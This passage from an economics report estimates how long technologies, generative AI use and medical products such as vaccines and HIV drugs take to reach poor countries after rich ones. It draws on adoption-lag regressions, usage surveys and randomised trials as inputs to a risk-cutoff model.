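The evidence for a reversal is weak. The only inventions from after 1990 are the second, third and fourth generations of mobile networks, and these are measured by how many people live within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. The average intensity is 43% for mobile phones themselves and 44% for the internet. Coverage gaps also reappear with each new generation. WIPO reports that 12% of Africans had access to 5G in 2023, compared with 74% of Europeans.

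The 53% average is probably also too high. It covers all 1,275 usable country-technology pairs, including 347 from the advanced economies, whose own average is 100% by construction. Without those 347, the average is about 43% for developing economies, close to the 44% that Fink and colleagues report in a separate regression. The same adjustment would lower Comin and Mestieri's 47% to about 36%.

The WIPO economists had 2,233 country-technology pairs, of which only 57% gave usable estimates. They discarded the rest because the estimated arrival date was more than ten years before the invention or the estimate was too imprecise. Their abstract also gives an adoption lag of 15 years for post-2000 technologies, which doesn't match the 7 years for 3G and 2 years for 4G in their results.

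For inventions from after 1990, Fink and colleagues find that adoption lags fell by 7.0% with each later year of invention in advanced economies but by only 5.4% in developing ones, so the gap between the two groups grew in relative terms. This conflicts with the main message of WIPO's report, which states that lags are converging for virtually all newer technologies. However, the finding is based on just 12 estimates for advanced economies, and Fink and colleagues urge caution. The difference between the two rates is less than half its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. It also hardly matters in years, since the fitted lines put developing economies only about one year behind for each of the three mobile generations.

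### From adoption lag to delay

The averages of 45 and 41 years are adoption lags counted from invention, whereas the risk calculation needs the delay between countries. For electric cars, Fink and colleagues count from a General Motors prototype in 1973 and find an average adoption lag of 37 years. But the lag is between 36 and 38 years for most countries in the sample, so electric cars arrived in most of them at about the same time. (The data begin in 2010, exactly 37 years after the prototype, which may exaggerate how closely the dates agree.) For solar power, the average lag is 56 years from the first silicon cell, and even the quickest tenth of countries took as long as 39 years.

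We can estimate the gap in arrival from the lines that Fink and colleagues fit to the logarithm of the adoption lag:

advanced economies: ln(lag) = 3.673 − 0.00678 × (year of invention − 1820)

developing economies: ln(lag) = 4.538 − 0.0122 × (year of invention − 1820)

For an invention of 1880, the first line gives exp(3.266), or 26 years, and the second gives exp(3.806), or 45 years. Developing economies therefore got the technology about 19 years later. The table repeats this calculation for other dates and for the lines that Comin and Mestieri fitted to their smaller set of technologies.

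| Year of invention | Lag in advanced economies | Lag in developing economies | Arrival gap | Arrival gap from Comin and Mestieri's lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 39 | 94 | 54 | 42 |
| 1880 | 26 | 45 | 19 | 19 |
| 1950 | 16 | 19 | 3 | 6 |
| 1980 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 4 |

*Years, calculated here from the published regression lines. Gaps may differ from the rounded lags by a year.*

The WIPO lines cross for inventions of about 1980, which implies that later inventions would reach developing economies first. The exact date means little, because using only inventions from before 1990 moves the crossing to around 2027 and gives a gap of about 3 years for an invention of 1980. Comin and Mestieri's lines do not meet until the 2040s at the earliest. All of these versions put the recent arrival gap at a few years at most, compared with four or five decades at the start of the industrial era.

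Some regions were slower than the average. In their 2008 draft, Comin and Hobijn estimate that the telegraph reached sub-Saharan Africa 30 years after it reached the average country, and air freight 33 years after. But for the most recent technologies in their data, sub-Saharan Africa was only one or two years behind the average.

Generative AI arrived even faster. WIPO reports that ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release. If arrival were all that mattered, the delay for AI would be close to zero, and the risk cutoffs for rich and poor countries would differ only because of their incomes, growth rates and the value people place on their lives.

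But the gains from a technology can come long after it arrives, as Comin and Mestieri's simulation of the Industrial Revolution illustrates. They set the start of faster technological progress at 1765. Growth begins to accelerate around 1830 in Western countries and around 1870 in the rest of the world. Western growth reaches its full rate of 2% a year by 1900, while growth in the rest of the world is still only 1.5% in 2000.

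On this measure, poor countries started to benefit 40 years late and benefited fully more than a century late. The formula for the risk cutoff uses a single delay, which cannot represent both. A slow build-up after a 40-year wait would lower the cutoff further than the wait alone. Technologies also arrived much more slowly in the nineteenth century than they do now, so these dates are a poor guide to how long AI's gains would take to arrive.

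### Turning lower use into years of delay

Because arrival gaps are so short, most of the remaining difference between rich and poor countries is in how intensively they use a technology. The risk formula takes a delay in years, and there are at least two ways to convert a difference in intensity into a delay. Both calculations are original to this report, and they give very different answers.

Suppose first that a country using AI at 53% of the advanced-economy intensity gets 53% of the extra growth. If AI raises growth by 8 percentage points in frontier economies, from 2% to 10%, it raises the other country's growth by about 4.2 points. Under logarithmic utility, the welfare gain is proportional to the extra growth, so the country gets 53% of the full gain. A delay of *D* years would leave it with exp(−0.02*D*) of the gain, at the effective discount rate of 2%. Setting this equal to 0.53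 gives:

D = ln(1/0.53) / 0.02 = 32 years

Alternatively, lower use might leave the country permanently at 53% of the income it would have had with full use, while its growth rate eventually matches that of the frontier economies. A delay would have the same long-run effect. Each year without AI costs the country 8 percentage points of growth that it never recovers, so:

D = ln(1/0.53) / 0.08 = 8 years

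The choice between them has a large effect on the risk cutoff under logarithmic utility but almost none when the curvature is 2.

| Effect of 53% intensity | Equivalent delay, logarithmic utility | Risk cutoff, logarithmic utility | Equivalent delay, γ = 2 | Risk cutoff, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0 years | 36% | 0 years | 4.9% |
| 53% of the extra growth | 32 years | 23% | 6 years | 3.8% |
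| 53% of the income level | 8 years | 33% | 8 years | 3.6% |

*Calculated from Jones's formula for income gains alone, with 10% growth under full use of AI, 2% growth without it, an effective discount rate of 2% and a value of a year of life of 6.*

When the curvature is 2, 6.2% annual growth brings people close to the ceiling on well-being almost as surely as 10% growth, so losing nearly half of the extra growth is only as harmful as a 6-year delay. Under logarithmic utility there is no ceiling, and the harm to the country from slower growth keeps increasing over time.

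The results also depend on the other assumptions. With an average intensity of 43%, the two delays under logarithmic utility become 43 and 11 years. For the tenth of cases with the lowest use, where intensity is 17% or less, they are at least 90 and 22 years. If AI added only 1 percentage point to growth, having income permanently limited to 53% would be equivalent to a 63-year delay, and the second method would give a longer delay than the first.

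Nobody has established that either conversion holds for AI. Intensity measures quantities such as telephones or tonnes of steel, and the gains need not be proportional to them. If firms in a poor country began with the most valuable uses, half the use would bring more than half the gain. The gain would be smaller if they lacked the equipment, skilled staff or reliable electricity that make AI productive. We cannot tell from past technologies whether AI would raise growth by 8 points anywhere, or for how long.

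Lower use also affects people differently from delay. A country with a 32-year delay gets nothing from AI for a generation and then gets the full increase in growth, whereas a country with 53% intensity gets a smaller gain from the start. The average person might be equally well off under both, but older people would much prefer the smaller, immediate gain. The conversion between lower use and delay may not apply to medical gains, since they depend much less on a country's own use of AI.

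A growth model of AI that assumes a 10-year delay therefore uses a value within the range of these conversions, but the adoption records do not show that 10 years is more accurate than other values in that range.

### Technologies and countries missing from the records

Comin and Mestieri chose their 25 technologies from the 104 in CHAT because they were major inventions with records from both rich and poor countries, including the early years of use. Fink and colleagues follow the same approach. This selection makes sense for estimating curves, but it favours technologies that succeeded widely. An invention that rich countries adopted and poor countries never did would have little chance of entering the sample, although this kind of case matters most to a poor country facing a shared risk from AI. Comin and Mestieri assume their technologies are representative of all those invented in the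 period.

The selection of countries has a similar effect. The 17 advanced economies in the WIPO study have data on almost 30 of the 31 technologies on average, while African countries have data on about 12. Only 16 countries have usable estimates for heart surgery, and the average adoption lag of 13 years does not cover places where patients still cannot get an operation.

Even where records exist, the method may not produce a usable estimate. Only 49 of 139 countries have one for the telephone, 23 of 110 for 2G networks and 20 of 117 for fertiliser. Comin and Hobijn give three main reasons in their draft. Some records are too erratic to reveal a curve. Others begin so long after the technology arrived that the curve has already flattened. In some African countries, decolonisation or civil war disrupted use, and growth then accelerated instead of slowing as the method requires. The averages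 therefore under-represent countries that have been through such upheavals, which may well be those where AI's gains would arrive last.

Unfinished adoption curves also make intensity hard to estimate. Intensity is meant to measure how far apart countries remain in the long run, but the 4G data cover only 2012 to 2023. The method therefore estimates the eventual gap from the first few years of use, assuming that every country's curve bends in the same way. Comin and Mestieri tested that assumption on their own technologies and could not reject it in 94% of cases. This is reassuring for old technologies with long records, but less so for new ones, where a country that has just begun to catch up may look much like one that will stall.

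Late adopters sometimes move faster than the pioneers. WIPO reports that genetically modified cotton took about 10 years to cover 80% of the cotton-growing land in the United States but 5 years in South Africa, partly because approval was simpler there. Clean energy has spread much more slowly. Nuclear power reached 1% of the market within 20 years in France, and solar power needed more than half a century to gain a material share. WIPO attributes such differences to cost, regulation and the infrastructure a technology requires. AI that runs on existing phones and internet connections may spread as quickly as the fastest of these technologies, while AI that depends on new power plants, factories or robots could take decades longer to have its full effect.

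## Who uses AI now, and what trials show about the gains

*Generative AI* tools, such as chatbots, produce text, images or computer code on request. Data on their use give an early indication of how quickly poorer countries are taking up AI.

### How many people use AI

Microsoft publishes the broadest comparison between countries, an estimate of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts this share at 27.5% in the Global North (mainly rich countries) and 15.4% in the Global South (mainly poorer ones). Three months later, the figures were 28.8% and 16.2%, according to *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026), a news-agency story in the Argentine online newspaper Infobae.

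| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap (percentage points) | South relative to North |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 57% |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 57% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 56% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 56% |

*Microsoft's estimates of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. The last column divides the South's share by the North's.*

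The gap in AI use between richer and poorer countries is widening in percentage points but has hardly changed in relative terms. In the latest quarter, the share of people using AI grew by about 5% in both groups.

These figures give a rough usage lag, with the Global North as a proxy for the United States. The North's share rose by about 6 points in the year to mid-2026. If it grew at the same rate before then, it passed the South's current 16.2% around mid-2024, so the South is about two years behind. At its own pace of about 3 points a year, the South would need four years to reach the North's current level. If AI's income gains also arrived four years late, the risk cutoff in Jones's model with a curvature of 2 would fall only from 4.9% to about 4.2%. But these data count anyone who tried a chatbot once as a user, which is very different from earning more because of AI.

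Usage also varies widely within each group. The United Arab Emirates leads the ranking at 73.3%. South Africa reached 23.1% in the first quarter of 2026 and ranked 46th of 147 economies, according to the South African technology news story *SA holds its own as global AI adoption accelerates* (IT-Online, 2026). Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, an earlier edition of the series, found that fewer than 10% of working-age people used AI in some of the least developed countries in Africa and Asia.

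According to The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026), Microsoft observes AI use mainly through Windows computers and its own products, such as the Bing search engine. It captures only part of the use on Apple devices and lacks solid data for China, Russia and Iran. It then adjusts its figures for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices.

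These adjustments matter most where people go online mainly by phone, because few of them appear in the Windows data. Several people who share a device may also be counted as one user, which could make AI use in poor countries seem lower than it is. But people there who own Windows computers are probably richer and better educated than those with only a phone, so treating them as typical would make AI use seem too high.

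*The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, reports that an International Monetary Fund paper finds poor countries lag in using large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Like Microsoft, the IMF studied AI-related activity on Windows devices, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used different kinds of data.

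### Larger gaps in other data

Anthropic's *Uneven Geographic and Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) measures how much each country uses the company's Claude chatbot. It divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means use in proportion to that population. Singapore scored about 4.6, Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. On average, a working-age person in Singapore used Claude more than 20 times as much as one in Nigeria.

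Anthropic also found that a country with 1% higher income per person tends to have about 0.7% higher use. On that basis, a country with a tenth of another's income would use Claude about a fifth as much. The index counts conversations rather than people, so a programmer who uses Claude all day counts for far more than someone who asks it one question a month. It leaves out other chatbots, and countries such as China and Russia where Anthropic does not offer Claude.

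World Bank economists Liu, Huang and Wang (2025) found an even larger gap in website traffic. In *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, they estimate that 24% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT by mid-2025. The share was 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. Website traffic misses people who use only the phone app, and the upper-middle-income figure is low partly because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China. Neither problem seems large enough to explain the more than 30-fold gap between high-income and low-income countries.

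OpenAI's records show a more encouraging trend. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 10% of the world's adults used ChatGPT by July 2025, and that use had grown faster in lower-income countries than in richer ones. The data cover personal accounts but not business subscriptions. The gap between countries can still widen when use grows faster from a low starting point. If use doubles from 2% to 4% in one country and rises from 20% to 25% in another, it has grown much faster in the first country, but the gap has widened from 18 to 21 percentage points.

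All of these sources except OpenAI's study measure how far poorer countries lag behind rich ones in AI use. Their estimates of use in poorer countries range from a little over half the rich-country level to about a thirtieth of it. Microsoft's 56% is the least relevant to the poorest countries because it averages them with large middle-income economies and counts light and heavy users equally.

### From free chatbots to paid and automated use

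ChatGPT had users almost everywhere within days of its release, but most of what people do with a free chatbot adds little to a country's output. Chatterji and colleagues found that by June 2025, 73% of messages from personal accounts were unrelated to work, though people may still value this help. Infobae reports that people in the Global South more often use AI to learn and gain new skills, while people in the North mostly look for information and recommendations.

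Hungary ranked 20th in the world for AI use in the second quarter of 2026, with 33.3% of working-age people using it, just ahead of the United States at 33.0%. *Van valami, amiben Magyarország maga mögé utasította az egész régiót* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság, includes Microsoft's own warning that these rankings do not show how much each country gains economically. It also describes a Microsoft survey of 20,000 workers who use AI in ten countries. The benefits they reported were more than twice as strongly related to workplace factors, such as company culture and support from managers, as to their own attitudes and behaviour.

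Businesses can automate more work by connecting their own software directly to an AI model. Anthropic found that 77% of this use involved handing whole tasks to the model, compared with about half of conversations with its chatbot. This automated use could matter more for economic growth than casual chatbot use, but Anthropic did not break it down by country.

There are good reasons to expect AI's benefits to arrive later in poor countries. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* concludes that AI is spreading quickly in developing countries by historical standards, but that people there use it less often and less effectively. It warns that AI may remain confined to a few cities and elite institutions even where investment is rising.

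Price is one obstacle. Someone can download a chatbot for free, but a company that processes thousands of documents must pay for every *token*, a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes. Coefficient Giving notes that these bills are becoming a burden even for rich American companies. A $20 monthly subscription would cost 0.6% of income for someone who earns $40,000 a year, but 24% for someone who earns $1,000.

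Low wages also reduce the benefit of automation. In an example from the same essay, a robot that does one person's work costs $50,000 a year. It saves an employer $15,000 in Seattle, where a worker costs $65,000, but adds $48,000 to costs in Lilongwe, Malawi, where a worker costs $2,000. Software is much cheaper than a robot, so the difference is smaller for office work. But banking, law, software and other office-based industries make up much more of the American economy than of Mali's, where farming and mining are more important. Even if both countries got the same AI model on the same day, American firms would have more work it could do.

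### What could shorten or lengthen the delay

AI has become much cheaper for a given level of ability. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model that performs as well as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. This helps a school or small business that needs only a basic model, but it helps less when the economic gains come from the newest systems, which cost more and may use many more tokens per task.

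*Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18* (2026), an article in the Austrian newspaper Heute, reports Microsoft's latest findings, including that open-weight models could also lower the barriers to access. An organisation can adapt such a model to a local language and run it on its own computers. Chinese companies have released many of these models. If Amodei is right that Chinese AI is rarely more than a year behind the American leaders, poor countries may get access to capable AI about a year late, though running the best open-weight models still takes expensive hardware.

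Developers can lengthen the delay by limiting access to their strongest models. If a company first offers a potentially dangerous model only to selected customers, most of those customers will probably be in frontier economies. A country without its own AI developers can do little except wait or use a weaker model.

Existing phone and internet networks have allowed chatbots to spread without new infrastructure, but many people still lack a connection. Microsoft reports that 65.7% of people in the Global South have internet access, compared with 90.1% in the North. The shares with electricity are 88.9% in the South and 98.1% in the North, and the shares with basic digital skills are 48.2% and 70.1%.

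Differences in internet access and digital skills may explain roughly half of the gap in AI use between the North and the South. In the first quarter of 2026, 15.4% of working-age people in the South used AI. If internet access had matched the North's and AI use had risen in proportion, the share would have been about 21%, closing almost half of the 12.1-point gap. Also raising digital skills to the North's level would have brought it to about 22%. This calculation probably overstates the effect of internet access, because Microsoft uses data on access to produce its estimates of AI use. The people who are still offline may also be poorer and less interested in AI than those already online.

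Reliable bandwidth is harder to provide than basic coverage. Undersea cables carry more than 99% of international data, and WIPO says damage to them commonly causes internet shutdowns. Sub-Saharan Africa is especially vulnerable. An interruption that annoys someone chatting with an AI system could be very costly for a company that depends on one to run its business.

According to Coefficient Giving, smartphones took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa, even though they are fairly cheap consumer goods. AI can spread through the phones people already have, but many people still have none.

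Language is another barrier, though this barrier is shrinking quickly in some places. On a broad test of knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 50% in Japanese, 20 points below its score in English. The later GPT-4o scored around 80% in Japanese, and the gap with English narrowed to 9 points. Microsoft credits better performance in Asian languages for part of Asia's growth in AI use. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI rose by 43% in South Korea and 34% in Japan, compared with about 20% in the Global North as a whole. New government policies also took effect in Japan around this time, so language may not explain all of the growth there.

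Some poorer countries in Asia have been catching up as well. Microsoft had earlier found that Laos and Malawi, where most people speak languages with little training data, used AI less than their incomes and internet access would predict. Since then, use has risen by 31% in Laos and by about 25% in Vietnam and Cambodia. Twelve of the 15 countries where AI use grew fastest are in Asia, and none are in Africa. Developers test models in Swahili and Yoruba, but training data for many other African languages remain scarce.

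Better translation, cheaper models and wider phone ownership could bring chatbots to most people within a few years. They would do less for companies that also need reliable power, digital records and managers who know how to reorganise work. The gap in business use is therefore likely to last longer than the gap in how many people use chatbots.

### Do people gain from using AI?

Usage data cannot separate the effects of AI from the advantages of the people who choose to use it. Randomised trials deal with this problem by choosing at random which participants get AI. Several research teams have run such trials in low- and lower-middle-income countries, mostly with models that are now a few generations old.

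*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke, Delecourt and colleagues, 2023) describes a five-month trial in Kenya that measured how an AI adviser affected the revenues and profits of 640 small-business owners. The treatment group could use WhatsApp to ask for advice from a system based on OpenAI's GPT-4, while the control group got a standard business guide.

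On average, the AI adviser made no difference. Owners whose businesses were doing well at the start improved their results by just over 15%, but those whose businesses were doing poorly ended up about 8% worse off. (The first version of the paper put these effects at about 20% and 10%.) Both groups asked for advice, but messages from the owners of weaker businesses suggest that they asked about harder problems, which may explain the different outcomes. This explanation is less certain than the main result because the economists looked for it after seeing those outcomes.

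A better model might give struggling owners better advice, but it could not lend them money, bring in customers or fix a poor location. The number of AI users can also be a poor guide to economic gains, since everyone in the Kenyan trial's treatment group had access and the average gain was still close to zero.

School trials have had more positive results. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) studied a six-week after-school programme in Benin City, Nigeria. First-year senior secondary students practised English with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, with guidance from teachers. They scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than students who did not take part on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. A gain of this size would move an average student ahead of about 62% of the comparison group.

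The effect on English alone was smaller, at 0.23 standard deviations, but it better measures the tutoring's effect on ordinary schoolwork. The economists equate the programme's learning gains with one and a half to two years of normal schooling. That figure looks large partly because students in many poor countries learn little in a normal school year. Girls gained more than boys, and students who already had good marks gained more than weaker students.

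*Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson, Kozhakhmetova and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of Rori, an AI maths tutor that works through WhatsApp, with about 1,000 students at 11 schools in Ghana. The treatment group used Rori for an hour a week for eight months, in addition to their normal lessons, and their maths scores improved by about 0.37 standard deviations more than those of the other students.

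Both school programmes gave students extra time to study, so the trials do not show how much of the improvement came from AI. An extra hour with a human tutor or a good textbook might also have helped. This may not matter much to a government that could never hire enough tutors, as long as the AI programme is affordable and still works without researchers supervising it.

Unsupervised use of AI can harm learning. In Turkey, an upper-middle-income country, Bastani, Bastani, Sungu and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 1,000 high school students different kinds of help with maths practice. Those who used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems correctly than students without AI, but did 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* reports that a version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.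 Many students use ordinary chatbots, so the supervised sessions in Nigeria are probably a poor guide to how teenagers fare with chatbots on their own.

Some useful farming advice can be delivered with simple technology. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) cites the organisation's earlier findings that weather forecasts sent by text message increased crop yields in sub-Saharan Africa by 66% in the best case. AI could make such forecasts more accurate in the tropics, and farmers would need only a basic phone to receive them. However, farmers have often been slow to adopt new methods because they distrust the advice or cannot afford to risk their crops.

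Trials of AI in clinics are also under way, but they concern health more than income.

### From a trial to national income

A successful trial shows that some people benefited under certain conditions. To estimate the effect on a whole country's income, we would also need to know how people outside the trial were affected. A Kenyan shopkeeper who follows good AI advice may sell more because customers have left a shop across the road. The country then gains much less than the shopkeeper does, and the shopkeeper's advantage may disappear if both shops get the same advice.

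Education takes a long time to affect national income even when it works. Suppose that tutoring makes every new group of school leavers 5% more productive and that people work for 40 years. After ten years, about a quarter of the workforce would have had the tutoring and average productivity would be about 1.25% higher. It would take 40 years to reach the full 5%. Poor countries have young populations, so their workforces would change faster, but most of the economic benefits could still come decades after a six-week trial.

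Mobile money shows that a technology can improve people's lives without raising productivity much. M-Pesa, a Kenyan service for sending and storing money by phone, reduced poverty and helped families cope with sudden losses of income. Rethink Priorities found much weaker evidence that mobile money raised productivity across the economy, since most people used it to make payments rather than build capital. AI advice and tutoring might follow the same pattern. In the risk calculation, they would then count as an early welfare gain, while the large rise in growth that Jones assumes could be many years away.

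A country's ability to turn a new technology into higher output depends on its existing skills, institutions and infrastructure, which economists call its *absorptive capacity*. A research team can supply some of this during a trial by training teachers, providing computers and solving technical problems, but a national programme would have to do the same in every district. Effects often shrink when governments expand a small programme, although cheaper and better AI could offset some of the loss.

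Trials also don't measure how AI use abroad affects a country. Many developing countries have grown by exporting manufactured goods, and some now export services such as customer support and data processing. The World Bank warns that AI could reduce demand for both kinds of exports as companies in rich countries automate the work. A Kenyan firm in the control group could lose a foreign contract as easily as one in the treatment group, so comparing the two groups would not reveal the loss.

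## How soon medical gains reach poor countries

In the risk model, halving the death rate raises a country's cutoff from 4.9% to 29%, so the cutoff depends heavily on when better medicine arrives.

AI could improve health in poor countries by helping researchers in frontier economies discover drugs and vaccines, and by helping health workers in poor countries directly. New drugs and vaccines would have to reach patients in the same way as any others, so the best guide to the delay is how long earlier medical products took. Most of the fall in deaths comes with *wide coverage*, when at least half of the people who need a product receive it. This can be many years after the product's *first delivery* to poor countries.

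### Childhood vaccines

American regulators licensed the first hepatitis B vaccine in 1981. The Gambia began vaccinating infants in 1986 as part of a large trial, but most African countries waited until after 2000. A three-dose course cost around $100 at first, and hepatitis B usually kills through liver disease decades after infection, so health ministries with small budgets had more urgent uses for the money.

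Asian manufacturers later cut the price of the vaccine to less than a dollar a dose, and Gavi, an international fund founded in 2000 to buy vaccines for poor countries, began to pay for it. Manufacturers also combined the vaccine with older childhood vaccines, so nurses could give it during visits that families already made. The World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF estimate that coverage in Africa was around 70% by 2010.

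That was almost 30 years after the United States licensed the vaccine, but poor countries' delay behind rich countries was about half as long. The United States did not recommend the vaccine for all infants until 1991, and coverage among young American children did not reach about 70% until 1995.

In 2000, American children began to receive the first pneumococcal vaccine for infants, which protects against a major cause of pneumonia and meningitis. No poor country introduced it until 2009, when Rwanda and The Gambia did. It cost about $60 a dose in the United States, and the original version left out some strains that are common in Africa. To encourage manufacturers to supply poor countries, donors promised $1.5 billion in extra payments to companies that would sell suitable vaccines for no more than $3.50 a dose.

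Even with this money, the countries that Gavi supports did not reach 50% coverage until about 2019, roughly 16 years after the United States. India, which has more births than any other country, began its phased introduction only in 2017.

### HIV treatment

Patients in rich countries had access to effective combinations of HIV drugs from late 1996. Several years later, only 70,000 to 100,000 of the more than 4 million Africans who needed treatment were getting it, according to the United Nations magazine Africa Renewal.

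Price was the first obstacle to HIV treatment. According to Open Philanthropy's *A Dollar A Day*, the yearly cost per person fell from more than $15,000 in 2000 to about $1,000 in 2001, after activists persuaded companies to offer charitable prices to pilot projects. A new market for generic drugs lowered it to about $350 by 2003, and further work on that market reduced it to $140 by 2005.

After the price of HIV treatment had fallen by 99%, most patients still went without it. *Leaving no one behind* reports that 6.6% of people with HIV worldwide received treatment in 2005, 24.7% in 2010 and 62% in 2018. Treatment still needed funding at the lower price, and large donor programmes began only in the early 2000s. There were also too few doctors. Malawi had about a hundredth as many per person as the United States, so health services trained nurses to manage treatment and switched to simple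 combination pills that did not require frequent laboratory tests.

HIV treatment spread unevenly across sub-Saharan Africa. *When will sub-Saharan Africa adopt HIV treatment for all?* reports that 47% of people with HIV in the region were on treatment in 2015. By the end of 2019, coverage was 82% in Botswana but 45% in Ghana, according to *Voluntary Counseling and Testing, Antiretroviral Therapy Access, and HIV-Related Stigma*. Poorer countries also trailed richer ones. *Trends and effects of antiretroviral therapy coverage during pregnancy on mother-to-child transmission* reports that coverage among pregnant women with HIV was already 50% in the region's upper-middle-income countries in 2010. At their average pace, the region's low-income countries needed another five or six years to reach that level.

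The risk formula uses a single delay, which we can estimate from these figures. By the end of 2025, 32.1 million people were on treatment, according to UNAIDS's *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026), or about 78% of all people with HIV. If we count 78% as full coverage and add up each year's shortfall since 1996, the gradual roll-out had the same total shortfall as 17 years of no treatment followed by full coverage. Rich countries also took a few years to roll out treatment, so the delay between rich and poor countries was about 15 years.

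This calculation probably overstates the delay in saving lives. Until 2015, WHO did not recommend treatment for everyone with HIV, and programmes gave priority to the sickest patients, who had the most to gain. AIDS deaths peaked in the United States in 1995 and worldwide in about 2004, a gap of only about nine years.

### COVID-19 vaccines

Britain gave its first COVID-19 vaccinations outside clinical trials in December 2020, and Ghana received doses from COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme, in February 2021. By the end of that year, about 70% of people in high-income countries had received two doses, while fewer than 10% in low-income countries had received even one. Rich countries had bought most of the early supply in advance, and India had halted vaccine exports during its own outbreak.

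The first delivery of COVID-19 vaccines was delayed by less than three months, but only about a third of people in low-income countries ever received a dose. By the time doses became plentiful in 2022, many people saw little reason to get vaccinated, and clinics lacked staff and cold storage. The loss was smaller than the gap in coverage suggests, because young populations had less to gain from the vaccine, especially after most people had been infected.

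### A faster start with lenacapavir

Lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection, prevents almost all HIV infections. Its American manufacturer, Gilead Sciences, licensed six generic drugmakers to make it in October 2024, eight months before US regulators approved it for prevention. The licences cover 120 low- and middle-income countries and require no royalties (Fierce Pharma, *Generics makers to sell Gilead's Yeztugo at $40 a year*). Donors also ordered doses early, at their own risk, because manufacturing takes a long time (allAfrica, *In Eswatini, an HIV Breakthrough Delivered*).

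The first injections of lenacapavir, an HIV prevention drug, reached Eswatini and Zambia in November 2025, five months after US approval. The Global Fund's *Prevention Breakthrough* (2026) calls it the first HIV prevention product to reach rich and poorer countries in the same year. The Global Fund finances HIV programmes internationally and paid for much of the roll-out, so it has an interest in presenting the roll-out as a success, but the dates are not in dispute. The Global Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026) reports that generic doses arrived in Zambia a year after the first injections.

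Generic lenacapavir injections for HIV prevention cost $40 a year, compared with about $28,000 for the branded drug in the United States. In allAfrica's *U.S. FDA Approves First Generic Injectable Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention* (2026), the head of the health agency Unitaid says the best HIV treatment reached poorer countries in four years, while earlier ones took ten.

Coverage of the HIV prevention injection is still very low. More than 189,000 people had received a first dose by November 2026, according to Business Standard's *Hetero begins shipments of generic HIV prevention drug to 3 African nations* (2026). The United Nations wants 20 million people to be using antiretroviral drugs for prevention by 2030, including both daily pills and injections. South Africa had 31,297 users in late July and offered the injection at about 8% of its public clinics. Researchers cited in Mail & Guardian's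 *#Aids2026* (2026) estimate that 1 to 2 million people there would need it each year to end AIDS as a public health threat by 2043.

Supply has been the main constraint so far. A Doctors Without Borders clinic in Eswatini received 70 doses of the HIV drug and used them within weeks, according to *HIV jab demand outstrips supply in African rollout* (The Independent, Uganda, 2026). The Global Fund plans to deliver four times as much in 2027. It is too early to estimate any delay in wide coverage in poor countries, because the drug is new in rich countries too.

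Some middle-income countries may wait longer than much poorer ones. Gilead's licences exclude 26 countries, including Brazil and Mexico. Together, the 26 have more than a quarter of new HIV infections. Poorer countries depend on donors, who can withdraw their funding. IBTimes UK's *'The Science Has Done Its Part'* (2026) reports that international HIV funding fell by 18% in 2025 and that, in countries with data, about 446,000 fewer people received prevention pills than in 2024.

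| Product | First use in rich countries | First delivery to poor countries | Delay in first delivery | Delay in wide coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B vaccine | 1982 | 1986 | 4 years | About 15 years |
| Pneumococcal vaccine | 2000 | 2009 | 9 years | About 16 years |
| HIV combination treatment | 1996 | About 2000 | About 4 years | About 15 years |
| COVID-19 vaccines | December 2020 | February 2021 | Under 3 months | Never reached in low-income countries |
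| Lenacapavir | June 2025 | November 2025 | 5 months | Not yet known |

*Approximate dates. The delays in wide coverage are calculated here and compare similar levels of coverage, except for HIV treatment, where the figure comes from the yearly shortfall.*

First deliveries to poor countries have sped up far more than the spread of coverage. Donors also bought all of these products in bulk, and nurses can provide them with limited equipment. A new cancer drug or surgical technique would have neither advantage.

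### Life expectancy has converged more than income

Histories of single products could mislead if they leave out the many small improvements that lengthen lives, such as cleaner water and better care at birth. Becker, Philipson and Soares (2005), in *The Quantity and Quality of Life and the Evolution of World Inequality*, captured health as a whole by putting a monetary value on gains in life expectancy in 96 countries between 1960 and 2000 and adding it to income growth. On this combined measure, the poorer half of countries grew by 4.1% a year and the richer half by 2.6%. Health contributed 1.7 percentage points in the poorer half and 0.4 in the richer half, while income alone grew at almost the same rate in both.

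Usage lags show a similar pattern. China's life expectancy in 2000 was about 72, a level the United States had reached in about 1974, so China was about 26 years behind in life expectancy but 106 years behind in income. Mexico was about 20 years behind in life expectancy, a third of its income lag.
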